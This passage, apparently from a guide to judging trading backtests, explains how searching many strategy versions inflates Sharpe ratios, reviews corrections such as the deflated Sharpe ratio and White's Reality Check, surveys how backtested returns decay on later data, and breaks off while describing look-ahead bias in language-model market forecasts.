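Bailey and colleagues worked out in 2014 how high the best ratio will be on average. With ten one-year ratios drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best usually lies near the point that one draw in ten exceeds, which is 1.28. It can't fall far below that point very often, but it sometimes lands far above it, so the average is somewhat higher. For large batches, the best draw follows a known lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, whose average lies 0.577 units of width above its peak. The unit of width is the distance from the point that one draw in *N* exceeds to the point that one draw in 2.718 × *N*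 exceeds. For ten draws the second point is 1.79, so the average best ratio is 1.28 + 0.577 × (1.79 − 1.28), or about 1.57. The general formula is

Expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))] / √*y*

Here *N* is the number of independent trials, *y* is the number of years of data, γ is 0.577 and e is 2.718. Z⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of draws from a bell curve fall. Dividing by √*y* accounts for the smaller margin of error in longer records. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) checked the formula by simulating 10,000 batches of 100 worthless methods over one year. The best ratio in each batch averaged 2.50, and the formula gives 2.53.

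| Independent worthless trials | Expected best ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 14.9 |

The expected best ratio rises slowly with the number of trials, but a computer can quickly run thousands of them. A rule with only seven on/off settings has 2⁷, or 128, versions. Over one year, the best of 128 worthless versions has an expected ratio of about 2.6.

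The last column gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. It equals (one-year figure / *S*)², where *S* is the target ratio. They advise trying no more than 45 independent versions with five years of data, and no more than seven with two years. A simpler formula, 2 × ln(*N*) / *S*², gives an upper limit on the minimum length. For 45 versions and a target of 1, it gives 7.6 years instead of about five, so it is stricter.

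When someone tries 45 worthless methods on five years of data, the best ratio averages 1 but exceeds 1 in only about 44 percent of such searches. At 100 trials, it exceeds 1 in about 72 percent. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that someone who goes beyond 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless method with a ratio of 1. The minimum length is also too weak to serve as a pass mark, since a search that just meets it still has about a 44 percent chance of turning up a worthless method that beats the target. Bailey and colleagues describe meeting it as necessary but not sufficient.

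### A monthly rule found in random prices

Bailey and colleagues also ran such a search on 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, that they had generated as a random walk. They looked for the best rule for buying or selling short on a certain trading day each month, holding for a certain number of days, and getting out early if the loss reached a certain size. With 22 entry days, 20 holding periods, ten loss limits and a choice of buying or selling short, there were 8,800 combinations.

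The best rule bought on the 11th trading day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1 percent that its true ratio was below zero. The test would have been appropriate for a rule picked in advance, but this one was chosen for its results, and the prices contained no monthly pattern.

If the 8,800 combinations had been unrelated, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9 over four years. On average, the best of about 100 unrelated trials would have a ratio of 1.27. The combinations overlapped heavily, since buying on day 11 and holding for four days is nearly the same trade as holding for five. The estimate of 100 is rough because it comes from a single simulation, but it suggests how much the raw count of versions can overstate the size of a search.

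The same group later put a similar search online as a free demonstration. In its standard example, the best rule had a ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used for the search and −0.18 on the random prices that followed. The later ratio of such a rule is zero on average, but this average can be negative when prices tend to return to a mean. In a simulation where half of any departure from the mean disappeared within 138 steps, the versions that had done best in the first half tended to do worst in the second, because their earlier gains reversed.

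### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Since the best of many worthless trials has a predictable ratio, a judge can use that ratio as the hurdle instead of zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built this into a test that also corrects for returns that don't follow a bell curve:

DSR = Z[ (*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × *SR* + (*k* − 1)/4 × *SR*²) ]

*SR* is the chosen method's ratio per day (or per month, if the returns are monthly), *T* is the number of returns, and Z is the share of the bell curve below a given point. The hurdle, *SR*₀, is the one-year figure from the table above multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials.

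The two remaining letters describe the shape of the returns. Skewness, *s*, is negative when a method makes many small gains and a few large losses. Kurtosis, *k*, measures how often extreme returns occur, and is 3 for a bell curve. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with a yearly ratio of 1.59 over 24 months, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The confidence that its true ratio was above zero would have been 98.2 percent if its returns had followed a bell curve, but was 91.3 percent given their actual shape.

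*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* gives the example of a method with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, or about five years. The method's maker chose it from 100 trials whose yearly ratios had a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71, so the hurdle is 0.71 × 2.53, or 1.79 a year. Dividing the yearly figures by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives daily ratios of 0.157 for the method and 0.113 for the hurdle. The returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, and with these values the formula gives 0.90, which is below the usual standard of 0.95.

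Under the formula, a method whose true ratio equaled the hurdle would show 2.5 or more about 10 percent of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that this method's true ratio is positive, as stated in the post. That chance also depends on how many methods of its kind work.

The score depends heavily on the number of trials. The same record would score 0.994 after ten trials and 0.64 after 1,000. The score also depends on the spread of the ratios. With 100 trials, it would be 0.993 if the variance were 0.2 instead of 0.5. A maker could therefore make a method look better by adding many near-copies of one version to the log, which would shrink the spread.

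Even researchers who try to apply the test honestly may lack the data to calculate the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, estimated it from seven variants of a selling rule, the only trials that could still be rerun, although the documented trials had also varied other features. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had a log of 545 trials, but most had not recorded Sharpe ratios, so it used a theoretical value for the spread. With only 139 test days, the hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 annualized, and none of the study's trading strategies came near it.

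### Choosing on half the years and ranking on the other half

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different check, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which needs no formula for luck. The judge cuts the record into an even number of blocks, picks the version that did best on half of them, and looks at how it ranks on the other half. The judge repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks into two equal groups. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen version ranks in the bottom half of all versions on the blocks not used to choose it.

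In this invented example, a maker tried four versions of a rule over four years. All four have the same volatility, so returns alone can rank them.

| Version | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 1% | −2% | 0% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| C | −3% | 6% | 1% | −2% |
| D | 0% | −4% | 5% | 3% |

There are six ways to choose two years out of four. Choosing on years 1 and 2 gives A, which comes last in years 3 and 4. Choosing on years 3 and 4 gives D, which comes last in years 1 and 2. Choosing on years 1 and 4 gives A again, which comes last in years 2 and 3. The other three pairs all give B, which comes first twice and second once in the remaining years. The chosen version comes last in three of the six cases, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50 percent.

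If all the versions are worthless, the chosen one is as likely to land in the bottom half as in the top half, so luck alone would produce a result of 50 percent. *Backtesting and Validation*, a teaching chapter, gives 5 percent as the level above which to reject a backtest. The percentage applies to the maker's way of choosing, not to any one version. In the example, B looks steady, but a maker who picks the best performer over two years would miss it half the time. Four blocks also allow very few divisions, while 16 blocks allow 12,870.

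This method needs the full series of returns for every version, including the discarded ones. It also compares versions only with one another. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, point out that a group of strategies may all be truly profitable, so even the weakest can be worth having. If all the versions were equally good, the chosen one would land in the bottom half about 50 percent of the time, just as it would if all were worthless.

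### Testing 7,846 trading rules at once

The economist Halbert White's Reality Check tests whether the best of a set of rules beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, accounting for overlap among the rules. The tester first calculates each rule's daily gain over the benchmark and notes the largest average gain. The tester then draws blocks of days at random from the record, with repeats, to build an artificial history of the same length. Using blocks preserves the links between neighboring days.

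On this artificial history, the tester recalculates every rule's average gain and subtracts the rule's actual average, which leaves only the difference due to chance. The largest difference shows how well the best rule can do when no rule has an edge. The tester repeats this several hundred times, and the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest difference is at least as big as the best rule's actual average gain. The tester uses the same redrawn days for every rule, so two nearly identical rules get nearly identical results and count for little more than one.

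*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) applied this to a well-known finding. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had reported in 1992 that all 26 chart rules they tried on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986 beat holding cash. Sullivan and colleagues expanded the set to 7,846 rules that investors might have used in those years, based on moving averages, breaks above earlier highs or below earlier lows, trading volume and other signals. For each period they drew 500 artificial histories.

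The old finding survived the correction for all 7,846 rules. From 1897 to 1986 the best rule, which compared the index with its five-day average, gained 18.7 percent a year, with a corrected p-value below 0.002. The p-value does not account for the difficulty of collecting that profit. Over the full century to 1996, the rule made 6,310 trades, and a cost of 0.27 percent per trade would have wiped out its gains. When the researchers carried out each signal one day late, in case some closing prices were stale, the best rule's yearly gain fell from 17.2 to 7.8 percent. That gain was still statistically significant, but the best Sharpe ratio no longer was (p = 0.26).

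The correction mattered much more for later data. On S&P 500 futures, which are cheap to trade, the best of the 7,846 rules gained 9.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1996. Tested alone, it had a p-value of 0.04, which most researchers would call significant. Corrected for the search, the p-value was 0.91. This means that if none of the rules had an edge, the best of them would still do at least this well about nine times out of ten. When the rules were ranked by Sharpe ratio instead of average gain, the best rule had a p-value below 0.002 alone and 0.99 after the correction.

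The Reality Check can work against honest testers, because including hopeless rules can raise the level that luck alone would reach and so hide a good rule. Peter Hansen's 2005 Superior Predictive Ability test reduces this effect by changing how the resampled results are centered. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a less conservative correction. Both tests need the daily results of every rule, which the buyer of a trading tool almost never gets.

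### A higher bar for the t-ratio

Academic researchers often report a t-ratio, the average return divided by its standard error. It equals the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so the one-year column in the first table also gives the expected best t-ratio among worthless trials for a record of any length. With the usual threshold of 2.0 in either direction, a single test of a worthless strategy has about a 5 percent chance of appearing significant.

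Harvey and Liu show that testing more strategies raises the chance of a false positive above 5 percent. If ten independent strategies are worthless, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. They also express the correction for multiple tests as a lower Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008 in a single test. If it was the best of 200 strategies, the corrected p-value is 0.15, the same as for a ratio of 0.32 in a single test.

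Many investors cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half, which Harvey and Liu call a serious mistake. Correcting for the number of versions tried lowers the ratio in their example by 60 percent, but it lowers very high ratios by much less. By the same calculation, a ratio of 1.5 would fall only to about 1.3.

Researchers as a group have also tried many versions, without intending to. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, count at least 316 factors in the academic literature, meaning company characteristics or economic measures that supposedly explain why some shares earn more than others. They conclude that a new factor needs a t-ratio above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. With that threshold, a method with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 36 years of data instead of 16.

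A fixed t-ratio bar of 3.0 is easy to apply because nobody has to count the trials, but it is too low for large computer searches. The best of 1,000 independent worthless trials has an expected t-ratio of 3.26. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) notes that one recent system that proposes and tests investment ideas by itself accepts any idea with a t-ratio of at least 3.0. Because the bar doesn't rise with the number of ideas tested, the system will eventually accept worthless ones.

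### Which trials count

All these corrections depend on what counts as a trial, and a raw count can be too high or too low. It is too high when the versions resemble one another, as in the 8,800-combination search. Sullivan and colleagues measured the overlap among their rules with principal component analysis, which counts the separate patterns in a set of return series. The 26 original rules contained about 11 patterns that mattered, and a random sample of 500 from the larger set contained about 196. Bailey and colleagues recommend the same technique for estimating the number of independent trials, which their formula requires.

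Counting only the signals tried understates the search when a researcher combines several of them. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, used random numbers as signals to build strategies for real US shares. If a researcher tries 20 random signals and combines the best three, the t-ratio has to be almost 5 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. He found that combining the best *k* of *n* signals inflates the result almost as much as picking the single best of *nᵏ* signals, here 20³, or 8,000. Even a researcher who uses every signal can inflate the result by choosing each signal's direction after seeing the data. Five random signals with a t-ratio of 1 each, all pointed in the direction that worked, give a combined t-ratio of about 2.2.

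Other people's trials count too. Sullivan and colleagues argue that investors have tried chart rules for over a century, and that textbooks and newspapers repeat the ones that happened to work. Someone who takes a famous rule from a book and tests it once on the same old prices has run only one trial, but the rule became famous because it did well among the thousands that others had tried. They cite David Leinweber, an investment manager who searched a United Nations data disc and found that the best predictor of the S&P 500 had been butter production in Bangladesh. The butter rule is easy to reject because it is absurd, but a moving average picked the same way seems reasonable.

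Nobody can count this collective search exactly. Harvey and Liu note that researchers may have tried thousands of factors beyond the published 316. But a computer can keep count of one developer's own trials. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes an automated search that records each distinct strategy test in a ledger as it happens. The deflated Sharpe ratio then uses the recorded number of trials and the recorded spread of their results instead of the author's estimate. The ledger misses anything the developers tried by hand or remembered from earlier projects.

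### What a strict bar costs

Each of these corrections makes it harder for both worthless and good methods to pass. With 20 years of data, a method with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would reach a t-ratio of 2 about 59 percent of the time, but a t-ratio of 3 only about 22 percent of the time. A method with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach 3 about 93 percent of the time. Requiring a t-ratio of 3 therefore mainly excludes real methods with small effects, which are the most plausible kind in a competitive market.

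How strict the correction should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Harvey and Liu compare three corrections on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without correction, five pass at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by six, and only one strategy passes. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, and two pass. Both are designed to avoid even a single false discovery. The Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass, and four pass.

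Harvey and Liu think that the stricter approach suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, but that an asset manager who spreads money over many strategies can tolerate a few that fail. Someone who buys a single trading tool is closer to the space mission, because they would lose all the money they put into it if the tool were a false discovery.

Bonferroni's correction also becomes useless when there are thousands of overlapping rules. With 500 artificial histories, the smallest p-value Sullivan and colleagues could measure was 0.002. Multiplying that by the number of rules, 8,000, gives 16, which is meaningless as a probability. The Reality Check still gave informative results for those rules because it accounted for how much they actually overlapped.

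Correcting for the number of trials does not catch errors in the simulation itself. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass all of these tests and still show a clearly different Sharpe ratio in different backtesting software.

### When the seller won't say how many

A judge can ask the seller how many versions were tried, what range of values was tried for each setting, and which assets and periods were dropped. The return series of every version would be the most useful, because the judge could use them to calculate the spread, estimate the overlap and run any of these tests. *Machine Learning*, a paper on the website of the investment firm AQR, calls disclosure of the discarded results the key to the problem, and demonstrates it by reporting the trials behind a real strategy.

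Sellers rarely provide any of this. Bailey and colleagues write that a researcher who does not report the number of trials makes it "impossible to assess the risk of overfitting." *QuantCortex* (2026), a study of how to audit backtests, applies this principle to its own results. Where the history of trials is incomplete, it reports plain performance figures and does not present them as corrected for the number of versions tried.

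A judge can still estimate how many worthless trials would have been enough to produce the advertised result. Multiplying the advertised ratio by the square root of the number of years gives a figure to compare with the one-year column of the first table. A ratio of 1.5 over three years gives 1.5 × 1.73, or 2.6, which is what about 120 independent trials would yield on average. A laptop can run that many in an afternoon. The same ratio over ten years gives 4.7, which would take about half a million independent trials. Luck from trying many versions is then a much less likely explanation, and the judge should look harder for leaks from the test period, missing costs or returns with rare large losses.

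The seller's description of the method gives a rough idea of the number of trials. A rule with five settings that can each take ten values has 100,000 versions, and optimizing software may have tried them all, though many will be nearly identical. Odd values, such as a loss limit of 23 percent or an average over 47 days, probably came from a search. Round numbers from an older publication suggest less searching, apart from the search that made the publication famous.

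If about 100 trials could explain the result and the seller won't say how many were run, the judge has no reason to treat the backtest as evidence of skill. The seller can still offer results from prices that came after the method was fixed. A search through old data can't have fitted the method to those prices, although the seller could have run several methods on them and shown only the best.

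## How much backtested performance has survived on later data

Several studies have tested large sets of fixed-rule trading methods on prices from after the backtest period. In every set, the methods did worse on average than in their backtests. The drop ranged from about a quarter of the backtested return to more than all of it.

### 888 algorithms from an online platform

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm, backtest it and enter it in contests. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, who worked for Quantopian, studied 888 algorithms that its users had developed on data from 2010 up to a date in the first half of 2015. They ran the algorithms on prices from June 2015 to February 2016, allowing for trading costs.

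An algorithm's backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later ratios. Using it to predict the later ratio would have reduced the typical error by only about 1 percent compared with guessing the same average for every algorithm. Algorithms with higher backtested returns did slightly worse afterwards.

The short test period is partly responsible. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over eight months has a standard error of about 1.2 from luck alone. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, knowing every true ratio would explain only about a quarter of the variation in the measured ones. Wiecki and colleagues explained 17 percent with a machine-learning program that combined many features of each backtest. As a portfolio, the ten algorithms it ranked highest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.8 in the later period, against 0.7 for the ten with the best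 backtested ratios. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, cautions that Wiecki and colleagues tried several such programs on the same data, and that the whole record came from essentially one rising market.

Backtests predicted later volatility much better than later returns. Backtested volatility explained 67 percent of the variation in later volatility, and the largest backtested fall from a peak explained 34 percent of the variation in later falls. Volatility was more predictable partly because 170 daily returns are enough to estimate it to within about 5 percent, but leave the average return very uncertain.

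The more backtests a user had run, the larger the shortfall, as the theory of picking the best of many trials predicts. In a forum discussion of the study, the winner of Quantopian's first contest described an easier way to get a good backtest. He had searched the web for lists of shares that had done well over the backtest period and picked from those. His algorithm did very well during the one-month contest, but its performance then collapsed.

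### Strategies that banks sell

Professionals at investment banks build strategies for pension funds and other large investors. These strategies follow fixed rules, such as buying cheap shares or following trends, and the banks market them with backtests. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, started with about 3,000 such strategies and kept the 215 distinct ones with enough data. On average, these had 10.7 years of backtested results and 4.6 years of live results.

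LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* compares the backtests of 215 strategies with their live results. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median decline was 73 percent. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. Sharpe ratios fell by about 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies, those with many rules, filters and settings, than for the simplest.

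The median decline was still 62 percent when Suhonen and colleagues compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) treats this as evidence that the financial crash of 2008 and 2009 did not cause the decline. But nearly half of the strategies went live between 2005 and 2009, so the crash must have fallen within many of these three-year windows too.

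A newer and larger sample shows almost the same decline without relying on the crash years. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. To make the strategies comparable, Liu rescaled their returns to a volatility of 10 percent a year. Before trading costs, strategies with a full year of live results returned an average of 4.1 percent in the 12 months before launch and 1.0 percent in the 12 months after. Their Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10, or by about three-quarters.

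Liu also sorted the strategies into fifths by how well their type, such as momentum, had done in the year before launch compared with its long-run average. The fifth launched after the weakest years did about 0.8 points better after launch than before, while the two fifths launched after the strongest years did 3.5 to 4.5 points worse. Liu suggests subtracting 5 points from the expected return for each standard deviation by which the type's recent return exceeds its average. That seems like too much. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are on average about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of roughly 5 points between them implies only about 2 points per standard deviation.

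As at Quantopian, the backtests predicted risk better than they predicted return. Volatility was higher after launch for 49 percent of strategies, about what chance would produce.

Weak strategies can still be useful when combined. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports that 349 live bank strategies earned 0.80 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Those figures imply a volatility below 1 percent, so they probably describe a portfolio of all the strategies, whose ups and downs largely canceled out. The share strategies had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

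### Indexes before and after launch

A share index can have a history that starts before the index was created, because its provider can apply today's rules to old prices. Fund companies then launch exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares, to track the index. In a study by the research firm Morningstar, reported in ETF Stream's *Beware the backtest*, the median index had 10.5 years of backtested data, and a fund began tracking it less than four months after its creation.

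The fund company Vanguard examined 370 indexes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012). Institutional Investor's *Study Finds Many ETF Indexes Misleading* reports that 87 percent of them had beaten the US share market in the back-filled data, but only 51 percent did so after launch. In *The Smart Beta Mirage*, Huang, Song and Xiang studied "smart beta" indexes, which choose or weight shares by characteristics such as low volatility instead of by company size alone. The table gives the indexes' average yearly return above the comparison.

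| Study | Compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | US share market | +10.31% | −0.93% |
| Morningstar | Index of the same category | +1.4% | +0.39% |
| Huang and colleagues | Market-adjusted | About +3% | −0.5% to −1% |

In Vanguard's study, "after" means after the index went live, and in the other two it means after a fund began tracking the index. Vanguard's drop is probably so large because it compared indexes with the US market. An index of foreign or mining shares can beat that market for years even if nobody fitted its rules to past data, but a provider is more likely to launch the index after such a run. Morningstar compared each index with others of its kind, which removes most of this effect. ETF Stream's *Index outperformance ends when funds launch* reports the resulting figures.

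Huang and colleagues checked whether changing returns to the targeted characteristics, the timing of launches or the amount of money invested could explain the decline, and concluded that none did. They found strong evidence that providers had searched old data for rules that looked good. Providers had a reason to do this, because investors put more money into funds with better backtests.

### Academic predictors before and after publication

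Academic researchers do not usually sell what they find, though journals prefer striking results. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns, such as a share's recent performance or its price relative to figures in the company's accounts. For most characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest expected returns and short-selling the fifth with the lowest.

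The portfolios McLean and Pontiff studied earned an average of 0.582 percent a month during the original study period, 0.402 percent between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264 percent from publication through 2013, when the data ended. After allowing for differences between predictors, they estimate that returns fell from their original level by 26 percent between the end of the study period and publication, and by 58 percent after publication. The decline was larger for predictors with higher original returns.

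*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) updates these figures with about 200 published predictors. It splits the data at the end of 2005, when electronic trading had already made patterns cheaper to exploit. It also separates out the larger companies that make up 90 percent of the market's value. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
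|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies only | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Small companies' shares are expensive to trade and hard to buy in quantity, so the relevant figure for a large fund is the last one, which comes to less than 1 percent a year.

Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies* gives a milder result. In 2023 Quantpedia, which sells access to a database of strategies from academic papers, reran 355 of those strategies on data from after each paper's sample period. The median Sharpe ratio fell 44 percent, from 1.18 to 0.66, and the average fell 33 percent. Quantpedia did not subtract the risk-free rate, which raises both ratios. It also left out strategies it no longer updated, and if those included many failures, the real decline was larger.

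### Did the predictors ever work?

Researchers disagree about how many published predictors were real to begin with. Hou, Xue and Zhang rebuilt a large set of them in 2020 and found that only 35 percent earned a statistically significant return. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen report 82.4 percent in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an investment firm that may trade on such predictors.

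The difference comes from several choices. With a longer sample, some added predictors and different rules for forming portfolios, the rate rose from 35 to 55.6 percent. Leaving out predictors that were not significant in the original studies raised it to 61.3 percent. The last and largest increase came from replacing the raw return with the return beyond what each portfolio's exposure to the overall market would explain. For example, a portfolio that buys low-risk shares and sells high-risk ones tends to lose when the market rises. If it breaks even over a long rising market, it has done better than its exposure predicts, but it fails a test of raw returns.

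A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the rate to 75.6 percent. Jensen and colleagues prefer a model that assesses each predictor using evidence from similar ones, which raises the rate back to 82.4 percent. The rate is the same when they add data from 93 countries.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, defend the published findings on other grounds. They rebuilt 207 predictors by the original methods and got about the same t-ratios, on average, as the original papers. Seventy-four of the predictors had a t-ratio above 4, which a worthless predictor would reach about once in 16,000 tries. They estimate that luck and selective publication inflate the average published return by only 10 to 15 percent. They also argue that the estimates of Harvey and colleagues, who called most such findings probably false, imply that fewer than 10 percent are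 false. In their view, Harvey and colleagues confused predictors that miss a strict threshold with predictors that don't work.

Chen, a co-author of both the favorable review and the 2026 update, holds that the predictors were real but that traders have removed most of their value. Chen and Welch estimate how much of the remaining return is luck:

adjusted return = [1 − 1 / Var(*t*)] × measured return

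Var(*t*) is the variance of the t-ratios across all predictors. If every predictor were worthless, luck would produce a variance of about 1, and the formula would shrink every return to about zero. If the variance were 6, luck would account for a sixth of it, and the formula would keep five-sixths of each return. For larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so the formula keeps only 8 percent of each return and shrinks the best predictor's from 0.66 percent a month to 0.06 percent. Shrinking toward the average predictor's return instead of zero gives 0.13 percent.

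The favorable findings concern which shares will do better than others. Forecasts of the whole market's return have a much worse record. Welch and Goyal's tests showed this, and Chen and Zimmermann agree that such forecasts replicate poorly. A tool that predicts the next move of an index belongs to this weaker group.

### Telling the causes apart

A method's return can fall because the pattern was never there, because traders competed it away, because the backtest ignored costs, or because the market changed. The timing of the fall helps distinguish these causes.

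An accidental pattern should disappear as soon as the original data end. Some traders also read drafts and act on them early, so the 26 percent decline before publication is roughly the most that overfitting can explain. Chen and Zimmermann put the standard error of this limit at about 10 percentage points, so overfitting might account for anywhere from none to 46 percent of the published return. McLean and Pontiff also found almost no decline in the first 12 months after the data ended, which is hard to explain if overfitting was the main cause, though one year of returns is noisy.

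Competition should reduce a predictor's returns after publication, especially where trading is cheap. McLean and Pontiff found that, after publication, returns were lower for predictors that relied on easily traded shares, and that both trading volume and bets against shares with low predicted returns increased. When they compared predictors within the same month, publication was still associated with a 53 percent decline in returns, so a market change that affected all predictors at once can't explain the result.

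Other evidence is less clear about whether competition among traders causes the decline. Jacobs and Müller studied 231 predictors in 39 share markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Competition could explain this only if traders find the patterns harder or costlier to exploit elsewhere. Liu cites Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2022), who estimated the decline after publication at about 43 percent and attributed most of it to overfitting.

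Trading costs are the easiest cause to check, because a tester can calculate the later return with and without them. Chen and Welch cite earlier work in which the typical predictor's portfolio replaced about 40 percent of its holdings each month. If each purchase or sale costs 0.25 percent, trading reduces the return by 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.20 percent a month, about as much as the median predictor has earned across all shares since 2005.

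A tester can compare a strategy with others of its type to help explain why its returns fell after launch. If the whole type did worse, the backtest probably covered unusually good years. The strategy's maker may also have fitted it to the data if it fell behind its peers. Liu found both patterns. Strategies lost an average of 1.3 points a year relative to their peers, and most of the link between backtested and later returns disappeared when Liu measured the later returns against those of similar strategies.

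These tests work on hundreds of methods at once. For a single method, *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that falling returns do not by themselves show that too many traders are using the method, because changes in risk, costs or luck can produce the same decline.

### How far to mark down a backtest

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) notes that estimates of how much a Sharpe ratio falls on later data vary widely. The usual cut of half therefore does not suit every backtest. It is about right for published predictors before trading costs, but too small for bank strategies, which lost about three-quarters of their Sharpe ratio. For a new index, the evidence supports expecting little or no gain over the market. A larger cut is justified if the method has many rules and settings, if its maker ran many backtests, or if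 it was launched after strategies of its type had performed very well.

Cutting every ratio by the same percentage still gives too much credit to the best backtests. Suppose a bank strategy returned 15 percent in the last year of its backtest, after subtracting the risk-free rate, with a volatility of 10 percent. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.5, and a cut of 73 percent leaves 0.4. But among the strategies that Liu studied, each extra point of return in the year before launch went with only 0.137 points more in the year after. Starting from the averages of 4.1 and 1.0 percent, the estimate is

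1.0 + 0.137 × (15 − 4.1) = 2.5 percent

or a ratio of 0.25. This is rough, because Liu's slope comes from strategies of the same type launched in the same year. A ten-year backtest is also less noisy than a single year and deserves more credit, provided that the seller did not fit the method to it. Published predictors kept more of their differences. McLean and Pontiff's estimates imply that a predictor with an extra 0.10 points of monthly return in the original data kept about 0.05 of them in the period before publication.

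Even if the reduced Sharpe ratio is correct, a buyer may be unable to confirm it. A strategy with a true annual ratio of 0.4 needs about 25 years of results for its measured ratio to be two standard errors above zero, and one with a ratio of 0.25 needs 64 years.

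## Testing forecasts made by language models

A backtest of a language model can be worthless even if the seller writes one set of instructions and runs it on prices from 2015 to 2020 without adjusting anything. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents. Many of those documents describe what markets did. If someone asks a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its answer draws on years of articles about that month's crash and the recovery that followed.

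A language model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff. A backtest on earlier dates may measure the model's memory of what happened instead of its ability to forecast. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. It is harder to find than other leaks of future information because the information is inside the model, not in a data file that a tester can inspect.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna remembers by asking it how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, while always naming the more common direction would have been right 53 percent of the time. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. For periods after the model's cutoff, the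 correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

### A question with no news in it

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025, revised June 2026) presents a test that estimates how much a forecast depends on the model's memory. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, first rated 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price.

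The researchers then used a separate prompt to ask whether the share had closed higher or lower on the next trading day than on the day before. The prompt gave only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date. It told the model to rely only on what it recalled about that date and to answer "up", "down" or "unknown".

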